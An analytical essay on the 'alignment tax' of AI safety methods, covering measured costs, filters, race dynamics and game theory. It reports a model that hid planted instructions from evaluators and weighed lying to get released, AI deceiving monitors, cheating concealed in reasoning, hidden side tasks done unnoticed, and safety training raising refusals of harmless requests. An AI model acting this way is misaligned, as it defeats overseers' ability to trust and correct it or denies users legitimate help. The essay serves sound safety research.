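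If every developer adopted this method, the industry would appear to have solved the adoption problem, but the method might still not work. A high adoption rate shows only that developers can accept the method's alignment tax and that they believe in it or find it useful. Competition could make the problem worse, because if a superficial method and a thorough one pass the same tests, a developer under pressure will choose the one with the lower tax. Research to lower the tax therefore helps only if someone can distinguish thorough methods from superficial ones.

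MIRI thinks present training mostly changes surface behaviour. If developers reject versions of an AI whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may end up with a version whose dangerous reasoning is harder to find. MIRI also cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret during evaluations and tried, not very competently, to work out when lying would help it get released. Because the researchers planted the deception, the experiment shows that a model can hide a fault from its testers but doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one.

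Irving gave Reed a simpler example from around 2022, when he worked on a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow. The team had trained it mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism but readily wrote horrible racist poems. Anyone who had tested only the factual answers would have thought the problem was solved. Developers can fix an ordinary fault like this by changing the training data or the algorithm, if they notice it in time.

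Adding more methods may not remove the danger. Many developers rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in case one fails. Suppose a system has three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time, but if the same conditions defeat all of them, that rises to 10%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether alignment techniques share failures in this way. An AI much more capable than its supervisors could cause such a shared failure, since it might deceive both the people who rate its answers and the weaker AI systems that monitor it.

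### The case for step-by-step progress

Many researchers reply that developers don't have to solve everything at once. Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards gradually along with their models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* also quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that progress has been smooth and that new models are too expensive and improve too slowly during training to give one developer a decisive advantage, so developers can fail many times and learn from each failure.

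Some old worries have also eased. In 2019, prominent researchers debated whether an AI could ever understand human values. Modern language models learn a good deal about those values from the human writing they train on, before safety training begins. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lowers its estimate of the risk that this early training alone creates a coherent misaligned model from 5–10% to 1–5%. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, has lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if researchers make no further progress on alignment.

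The gap between Dalrymple's 5–8% and MIRI's 90% shows that today's evidence settles little. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position in between, finding that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

The delay that safety work causes can also shrink, as it did when OpenAI repeated the tuning of InstructGPT. AI systems now do part of the safety research, and Irving thinks theoretical work may be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. How much this helps depends on the steps that AI can't speed up. Suppose safety adds 24 months and AI makes 80% of that work ten times faster. The delay falls to about 6.7 months, of which 4.8 are work that AI didn't speed up. To fit the whole delay into a two-month lead, AI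 would have to speed up more than 90% of the work, no matter how fast it did that part.

AI also speeds up the rival. If it makes all safety and capability work ten times faster, the 24-month tax falls to 2.4 months, but a rival that was two months behind can catch up in about six days. The tax is still twelve times as long as the leader's head start, so automation helps only if it speeds up safety work more than capability work.

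The argument from gradual progress is therefore a stronger objection to MIRI's view than to Yudkowsky's. He wrote that alignment could be easy in theory and still make development take 50% longer in practice, so developers who learned from every failure could lose to a rival that didn't take the time to.

### What would separate the two sides

Both sides can explain why today's models usually behave well, but they disagree about what happens when an AI becomes more capable than the people supervising it. Irving recalls arguing about this with Dario Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expected a sharp change at the human level and thought results from weaker models couldn't show its direction. Leike accepts part of Irving's point, and told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy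 mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

A useful test would use a task where an AI clearly outperforms its supervisors but people can check the results later. Researchers would train a fault into the model, such as a habit of sabotaging certain work, and a second team would try to find and remove it using only current safety methods. They would then repeat the test with more capable models and supervisors of the same skill as before. If the second team kept removing the fault, including in situations the team hadn't trained the model on, the case for step-by-step progress would be much stronger. If the fault disappeared from the team's tests but returned elsewhere, and did so more often as the models improved, that would support MIRI's view and show that the methods give false assurance.

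MIRI could still object that a planted fault is easier to find than one that arises naturally, and that the most dangerous failures appear only in systems too powerful to test safely. A good result would therefore be less reassuring than a bad one would be worrying. Testing Yudkowsky's estimate would instead require measuring how many months safety work adds to each new generation of models. If that delay shrinks faster than the lead between developers, they could eventually adopt a safety method because it adds less delay. If it stays near a year or more while leads last only months, even a method that works will need a rule that applies to all developers.

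## How large the tax is in current systems

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the alignment tax ranged from about 1% more computing power to the loss of half of a model's reasoning accuracy. Its size depends on the method, the baseline and how much safety the developer gets in return.

### What safety training does to reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much reasoning ability a model loses when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. They used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built by training an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on problems with worked reasoning. They then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, going through the set five times. They compared two such sets, DirectRefusal, which they made themselves and which puts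 a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, and SafeChain, which uses long reasoning instead.

The table gives accuracy on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems), followed by the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that each model answered harmfully.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
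| Ordinary model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 31 points. Reasoning training had added 23 points, so the model ended up worse at these problems than the ordinary model it came from. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7 points. AIME24 scores are rough because the test has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems.

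Huang and colleagues repeated the test on GPQA with two more reasoning models built from the same ordinary model. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. It lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points without making the model safer, as harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But both of their datasets contain only harmful questions, with nothing to preserve the model's other skills. Mixing ordinary text into InstructGPT's training had recovered much of the performance it lost.

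Later methods lose less. Some improve the training examples, and others change the training itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one example of the second kind in its overview of the field, which is to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these remedies work but still leave a slight loss.

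*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more successful remedies, which uses a frozen copy of the model as its teacher. The student model writes its own answer to a question. The teacher receives the same answer, along with a hidden instruction to refuse if the question is harmful and help if it is harmless. At each word, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The two differ most in the first ten or so words, where the model starts to comply or refuse, so the training changes little in the rest of the answer.

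Fu and colleagues compared the new method with SafeChain and with ThinkSafe, which trains a model on refusals that the model itself wrote in advance. Each reasoning score in the table below is an average across five tests of mathematics, science and programming. The last two columns show results for the new method.

| Model | Reasoning before | After SafeChain | After ThinkSafe | After the new method | Harmful answers, before and after | Harmless requests refused, after |
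|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 66%, 15% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 | 49%, 4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 27%, 2% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 73%, 32% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 55%, 9% | 4.1% |

Across the five models, SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by an average of 4.5 points, ThinkSafe by 3.5 and the new method by 0.4. *SAVeR²* (2026), which describes another method meant to avoid this loss, would count no tax for the two models whose average score improved.

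Both of those models improved only at programming, however. On the three tests of mathematics and science, all five models scored lower on average, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. The programming gain may have little to do with the new method. SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's score on one programming test by 10 points, almost exactly as much as the new method did, while making the model more harmful overall.

Part of the tax also shifted from weaker reasoning to more refusals of harmless requests. Each model refused fewer than 2% of these requests on average before training, and between 4% and 12% afterwards. On one set of harmless prompts, Qwen3-1.7B went from refusing none to refusing 21%. A customer with an ordinary question about chemicals or security could well mind being refused more than a small drop in the model's mathematical ability.

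### Whether automated researchers avoided the loss

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults, including deception, flattery and unsupported claims, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. The best methods reduced all ten faults, even on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

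Chen and colleagues tested each method's effect on general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Knowledge scores held steady or rose in eight cases and mathematics scores in seven, but the method against reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task) lowered mathematics scores by 10 points.

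These methods passed because the check is coarse. Each test has 200 or 300 questions, so a method fails only if a score falls by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in capability but can't show that capability is unchanged. Any one of the ten drops in instruction-following could be chance, but if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand attempts. The results aren't fully independent, since they share the same questions and some share a model, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation.

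People also found the trade-off hard. Twenty-eight researchers with AI safety experience proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each and no chance to revise. For three of the seven, none of their proposals both improved the results of every safety test and passed the capability check.

The agents clearly reduced the development expense. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers. Running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, not counting the processors they train on. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced around 2,400 examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. The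 scores cover only the ten faults, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes both models.

### What filters cost to run

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put filters around it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller models that read users' requests and Claude's answers, and block exchanges that could help someone make weapons capable of causing mass casualties. They learn from artificial examples based on written rules about what Claude may and may not help with.

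The filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%, which is the tax by Leike's measure. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the refusal rate was also 0.38 percentage points higher with the filters, or about 19 more refused conversations. Anthropic's web post about the system, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes this increase as not statistically significant.

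*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its filters use. Anthropic began with a filter that reads each answer together with the question, which raised the compute used for filtering by about 50%. It then put a small filter in front that passes on only suspicious traffic, about a tenth of the total. Along with other efficiency improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Finally, it added a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers Claude already produces internally while writing an answer. The probe uses almost no extra compute and does most of the screening, which reduced the remaining compute by another factor of eight, for a total reduction of more than 40.

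| Cost | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1%, on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 points more than without filters, in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.05%, in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

The 2026 figures are from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The two systems guarded different models, and a filter of a given size adds a smaller percentage to the compute a larger model uses. This could explain some of the drop, but probably not much. Multiplying 1% by 40, then dividing by 1.5 to remove the 50% increase, gives about 27% for the old design, close to the published 23.7%. The refusal rates are harder to compare because they come from different customers, periods and models.

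### Reasoning that people can read

Developers can catch some bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning if the reasoning stays understandable and reflects how the model reaches its answer. In December 2025, OpenAI used the phrase "monitorability tax" for a downside of keeping the reasoning that way.

One part of the alignment tax may be a training signal that the developer gives up. During training, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores each attempt at a task. A grader that reads the reasoning can penalise a shortcut even when the final answer looks right. But as MIRI warns, this risks training the model to hide bad reasoning instead of removing it. A developer that wants honest reasoning therefore has a reason to show the grader only the answer.

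Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its training attempts, the resulting answers look correct, and the model's written reasoning reveals four-fifths of the cheating. A developer that hides the reasoning from the grader rewards cheating in 5% of attempts, while a rival that shows it to the grader rewards cheating in only 1% and may get a more capable and apparently more honest model. The rival's advantage lasts until its model learns to cheat without writing about it, after which the reasoning no longer reveals the cheating.

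A model's reasoning can become unreadable even if the developer keeps graders from seeing it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. The reasoning can leak into the grading by accident, or the model may reason in internal numbers instead of words. Training that changes the graded answer can also change the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

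Rewarding correct answers alone can also make reasoning harder to follow. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), it lowered a legibility score by 2.1 points relative to the original model, while training only for faithfulness (whether the model really uses the reasoning it gives) raised it by 1.5. A method that combined the two, with several other models acting as "listeners" to the reasoning, kept legibility high and improved accuracy. With a single listener, the accuracy gain disappeared.

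These results suggest that a model's reasoning can be readable without much loss of accuracy, but they don't measure what a developer gives up by keeping graders from reading it. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with a grader that reads the reasoning and once with one that doesn't, and compare the two on tasks where cheating can't raise the score.

### Time before release

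Published figures on time mostly count hours of work, which are a poor guide to how long a release is delayed. Safety training can be very short. Huang and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on eight processors for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain, whose longer reasoning takes more computing. Testing takes people far longer. Anthropic reports more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break its 2026 filters. That would take one person over 42 weeks at 40 hours a week, but 40 people working in parallel could finish in about a week.

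Public dates give an upper limit on how long testing delayed one recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is dated September 1, and the model's training data runs to June. Testing of the finished model therefore took three months at most. The delay caused by safety work was probably shorter, because some of that time must have gone on the rest of the training, and Anthropic also tests earlier versions while training continues.

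### One model under two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 offer an unusually clean comparison because they have the same parameters. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its extra safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in these fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands on a computer, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The safeguards therefore lowered the score by 5.1 points, or about a twelfth. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is roughly twice its standard error. The gap is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 5 points. In the previous generation, Mythos 5 scored 45% and Fable 5 scored 42%.

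The test may overstate the tax for most customers because its tasks lean towards science and advanced engineering, including computational biology, where the safeguards are more likely to intervene than in office work. For some customers, though, the tax is much higher than 5 points. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that users of Fable 5 were sent to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions". A biologist whose questions mostly go to the older model gains little by paying for the new one.

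The comparison also leaves out the effect of alignment training, which Mythos 5.1 has been through too, so the gap reflects only the safeguards that Anthropic added afterwards. For testing, Anthropic also makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. Running one of these on the same 66 tasks would show more of the tax, but it wouldn't show whether a less careful company could have built something better with the same resources.

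Even with its safeguards, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 (52.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3% on the public leaderboard). On this test, Anthropic could accept the tax and still have a stronger product than those two. A rival with an equally capable model and looser safeguards would have outscored Fable 5.1.

### Why the figures cannot be added

These losses can't simply be added into one number for a whole system, because some of them overlap. The 5-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 already includes whatever the filters blocked during the test, so adding a refusal rate would count the same loss twice. Safe methods also affect one another. Chen and colleagues note that fixing one fault can make another worse, which is why they had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten faults together when it trained the early version of Opus 4.8. Ten separate fixes that each lowered instruction-following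 by 10 points could lower it by much less than 100 points in combination, or could fail to work together.

The baselines differ as well. Huang and colleagues compare a safer model with a reasoning model that answered 60% of harmful questions, a model few established companies would sell. Chen and colleagues start from small open models already tuned to follow instructions. Anthropic compares two versions of a model that has had all its alignment training. *EvalSafetyGap* makes a similar point about older studies, which measured different aspects of the trade-off, including the side effects of optimizing a reward too strongly and the effects of blending two models' parameters.

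Results can differ even for a single method. The SafeChain paper reported that its method improved reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues found a loss of 7 points, and Fu and colleagues found anything from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 12.7, depending on the model. Some of the variation comes from the training data, since Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 harmful questions from a much larger dataset that also includes harmless ones.

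The published record probably also understates how much safe methods reduce performance. Researchers whose method lowers scores by 30 points will usually try something else and publish the version that worked. Each agent score that Chen and colleagues report is the best of about 150, which they note makes the results look better than they are. *Safety Tax* is an exception because it reports the loss as its finding.

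Developers also measure the alignment tax on their own systems and judge whether it is acceptable. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers called the original filters "practically viable". A year later, when presenting a more efficient system, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the old one's overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability". The overhead and refusals they cited were essentially the same as before, but their view of whether a company could accept them had changed. An outside evaluator with access to both versions of a model could check such claims and test whether the filters block useful requests that Anthropic's own tests don't cover.

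### Whether the tax falls or rises over time

There is good evidence that engineering lowers the tax for a fixed problem. In a year, Anthropic cut the extra computing its filters need from about 24% to 1%, while making them more effective. Successive training methods, tested on the same five models, reduced the average loss of reasoning from 4.5 points to 0.4. Larger models may also lose less. With the method of Fu and colleagues, the three Qwen3 models lost 5.8, 2.6 and 1.1 points in mathematics and science, from smallest to largest. But of the two R1-Distill models, the smaller lost 0.4 points and the larger lost 0.6.

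The tax may be low partly because the training changes little. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses a hypothesis that some kinds of safety training change a model's refusals more easily than its knowledge or reasoning. The evidence fits this for some models but doesn't establish it in general. Fu and colleagues' method keeps reasoning intact largely because it concentrates on the first few words of an answer. That may be enough to stop a model from helping with a crime, but it is less likely to correct a fault that appears halfway through a long task. A method that corrected such faults might impose a larger tax.

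There is also evidence that the tax rises with capability. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the models that had gained most from reasoning training also gave the most harmful answers, so there was more to correct. The best of the three models on GPQA lost 23 points from DirectRefusal, and the other two lost about 15 each. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and these three also differ in their training data.

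Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's filters because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, knowing that the filters would block some harmless work. The company also improved the filters, so they make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still intervene more often than those of the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic also sees weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor, because it is among the best models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed.

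More capable models also take on longer tasks, which gives a filter more chances to interrupt. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of steps, independently of one another, it will interrupt 0.5% of 10-step tasks but 39% of 1,000-step tasks. Anthropic saw a similar pattern when Fable 5.1 had to rebuild whole computer programs, in some runs as a team of agents. The fallback model, the older Opus 5, took over for fewer than 1% of turns, but 72% of runs had at least one such turn. A low refusal rate in short conversations is therefore a poor guide to how often filters will interrupt agents that work for hours.

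On Terminal-Bench, the gap between the restricted and the less restricted model grew from 3 points to 5 in one generation, a change small enough to be noise, while the restricted model's score rose by 14 points. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, with its safeguards, beat the previous generation's less restricted model, Mythos 5, by 11 points. On this test, then, the safeguards lowered the score by less than one generation of progress raised it.

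## How close rivals are and how they react to falling behind

A safe method is hardest to adopt when it would delay a developer by more than its lead over the next one. The fullest public record of leads comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report by The Decoder on the same data, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

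A developer can stay in the lead for longer than any one of its models. In scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took first place in March and its GPT-5.5 Pro replaced it in April. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro in June. OpenAI led for about three months, but each of its two models led for only about seven weeks.

The leads are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 went ahead by one point, 161 to 160. In May, the plausible range was 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 154 to 165 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order can also change when Epoch AI adds data and recalculates the scores. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in one edition but slightly behind it in the May edition. Some of the 17 changes may therefore be noise, and developers can't always tell from the index who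 is ahead.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At 14 to 15 points a year, one point is about 25 days of progress. The last column below applies that rate to the May scores.

| Model | Developer | Score | Points behind the leader | Approximate days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 2.7 | 70 |
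| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.2 | 3.2 | 80 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 155.1 | 4.2 | 105 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.6 | 7.8 | 195 |

Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading closed ones, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch calculated this lag by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date when the leading model of the time wasn't clearly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the leading model, the lag grows to six months. That fits the average gap of 8 points, or about 200 days of progress.

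The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. More recent figures for particular skills are also higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that these models trail by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, and a September finding of about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single figure for the gap hides which capabilities are behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months.

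A leading developer that delayed its work by two months to adopt a safe method would probably lose first place to another large American company but stay ahead of the open-weight models.

### The tax in days

An alignment tax in extra computing power can also be turned into time. Suppose that the computing power developers use for training grows fivefold a year, and that a safe method needs a fraction *x* more of it to reach the same result. If the developer can't get the extra computing sooner, it has to wait until normal growth supplies it, which takes

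$$\text{days} = 365 \times \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln 5}$$

Assuming computing grows fivefold a year, a method that needs 20% more computing delays a developer by about 41 days, and one that needs 1% more by about two. Slower growth would make any such delay longer. If computing grew only threefold a year, the 20% increase would mean a delay of 61 days.

On the fivefold assumption, a 20% tax delays a developer by most of the seven weeks that a typical model spends at the top, while a 1% tax causes little delay. Irving hoped a pause would allow algorithms that are 2 to 10 times slower, which corresponds to a delay of about 5 to 17 months. That is longer than the gaps between the largest developers in May, and the upper end is longer than any Chinese lag that Epoch reports. Yudkowsky's two-year delay is about fifteen times as long as a typical model spends at the top.

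A developer with enough money can buy more processors or take them from other work, and so pay the tax in money rather than time. Filters such as Anthropic's need extra computing when a model runs, so they delay the next model only if they take processors away from training. If the computing needed for training had risen by the same percentage, the 2025 filters would have caused a delay of about 48 days and the 2026 filters about two days.

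A loss of performance has to be compared with progress on the same test. On Terminal-Bench, safeguards lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score by about 5 points. Anthropic's public model had gained about 14 points in the roughly three months since Fable 5, so the safeguards set it back by very roughly a month.

### Whether a lost lead costs much

Being a month behind matters only if the developer loses money, customers or influence as a result, and a developer can evidently grow very fast without the highest overall score. Anthropic is the best available test, because none of its models led the index between 2024 and June 2026. Investor figures from 2025 nevertheless put it ahead of OpenAI in sales to businesses that build on their models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the market analysts SemiAnalysis, says Anthropic's sales had reached an annual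 rate of more than $65 billion by August 2026.

But Anthropic may still have been first at programming, which Kahn found was largely why businesses chose Claude. A lead in one skill may not show up in an index that averages many tests. Anthropic's growth is good evidence that losing first place on the index does a developer little harm, but much weaker evidence that customers tolerate a worse product. A safe method that made Claude worse at programming might have hurt Anthropic far more than its position on the index did.

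Developers much further behind have also survived. Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, scored 141 on the index with its September 2025 model and 150 with its April 2026 model. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba also kept releasing better models while months behind. Survival is a weak test, though, because large companies such as Alibaba and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses, and investors can support a smaller company for years before it makes a profit.

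Falling behind may affect the commercial use of a developer's models more than the developer's survival. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, although it came out only about four months after o1. That is surely an exaggeration, but it suggests that a strong test score and a low price weren't enough to win many paying customers. By August 2026 they judged that the newer open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If many customers now switch to those models, a small difference in quality or price matters more than Anthropic's earlier success implies.

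Leike thinks customers can switch easily, and so do Arbel and Tokson. Sellers seem to agree, since Cloutier and colleagues describe them competing for users in August 2026 by resetting limits on how much each customer could use. Easy switching has opposite effects on two forms of the tax. One form is a delayed release, which loses the developer little revenue when customers switch easily in both directions, because they come back. Suppose a safe method delays a release by 41 days, and a fifth of the developer's customers use a rival's model until the new one arrives. The developer loses about 2.2% of a year's revenue. If half of those customers never return, it also loses 10% of its revenue in every later year.

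If the safer model stays slightly worse, rather than just arriving later, customers who switch to a rival have no reason to return. The developer is then better protected if switching is hard. Leike's warning about a 10% tax is about a lasting loss of performance, so it doesn't imply that a 10% delay would be equally damaging.

The leader of the index changes often, so researchers could measure how sensitive the market is to these changes by comparing each developer's sales in the weeks before and after a rival overtook it, separately for programming, writing and other uses. If customers followed the index closely, market shares would swing every few weeks. A steady share would suggest that a developer can fall a month behind without losing much, at least if the rival doesn't stay ahead.

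### A race with repeated choices

In the race models of Armstrong and Emery and their colleagues, teams choose their precautions only once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a race with a fixed number of development steps, in which developers choose Safe or Unsafe each round. Safe reduces a developer's payoff by *c* and moves it forward one step. Unsafe has no such penalty and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. If *s* is 1.5, a developer that always chooses Safe takes 50% longer to finish than one that always chooses Unsafe, the same minimum delay that Yudkowsky proposed for shorter projects.

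Developers share the sales from each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large final prize. A developer that always chooses Unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it chooses Unsafe half the time, the probability is *p*/2.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies for developers: always being safe, always being unsafe, and starting safe but then copying the rival's previous choice. They simulate a population in which developers tend to imitate those who earn more, to see which strategy takes over. Roughly, the winner is the strategy that earns more against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

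The result takes only a few lines to derive when the final prize is much larger than the sales along the way. We can set the prize divided by the number of rounds in a safe race equal to 1.

- Two safe developers finish together and get ½ each per round. Two unsafe developers also share the prize but finish *s* times as fast, so each expects (1 − *p*)*s*/2. Both are better off safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.
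- If one is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe one expects (1 − *p*)*s* and the safe one gets nothing. Against the two possible opponents, a safe developer therefore gets a total of ½ and an unsafe one (1 − *p*) × 3*s*/2. Safety prevails only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With an *s* of 1.5, safety is better for both developers once the risk is above 33%, but they choose it only once the risk is above 78%. Between those thresholds they race, which leaves both worse off. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that beats all the careful ones.

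The cost *c* doesn't appear in either threshold because the money a developer spends on safety is trivial compared with a huge prize, so only the delay matters. Putting smaller values of *s* into the same formulas shows that even reducing the delay helps less than one might hope.

| Speed of unsafe development | Risk above which safety is better for all | Risk above which two developers choose safety | Risk above which five choose it |
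|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 94% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% | 92% |
| 1.01 | 1% | 67% | 91% |

Cutting the speed advantage of unsafe development from 50% to 1% lowers the risk at which two developers choose safety by only 11 percentage points, because the first to finish takes the whole prize, however narrow its lead. This is a pure case of the small-tax view. If safe and unsafe development were equally fast, the developers would share the prize, and any noticeable risk would make safety the better choice.

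Copying a rival doesn't solve the problem in such a race, because a developer that starts safe and then matches an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. Sharing the danger doesn't help either. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds when a setback also destroyed the safe developer's earnings, because a developer that has lost the race has little left to lose.

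The results change when the final prize is so distant that developers care mostly about sales along the way. In the paper's main example, the market is worth 4 per round and safety costs 1. If nobody catches unsafe developers, safety is better for both once the risk is above 50%, and copying a rival beats unsafe development once the risk is above 25%. Losing ground in the first round no longer matters much, and the threat of retaliation keeps both developing safely. Halving the cost of safety would lower the two thresholds to 25% and 12.5%.

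Whether a lower tax changes behaviour in this game therefore depends on when developers expect to earn most of their money. Anthropic's growth without a lead fits the slower race, where competitors share the sales from each round. A developer that expects self-improving AI to decide the outcome is competing for the final prize, and would skip safety work to gain a day.

Han and colleagues call safety "collectively" better when it raises developers' average earnings. Also counting harm to the public would put the first threshold well below 33%.

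The game also assumes that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the players on networks where each competes only with its neighbours. When all players had the same number of neighbours, the results were almost the same as in the original game. When a few had many competitors and most had only a few, unsafe development became much less common in nearly all the cases they simulated. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies. But the largest AI developers mostly compete directly with one another, so their race may be closer to the original game than to the uneven networks.

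### How people behaved in the race

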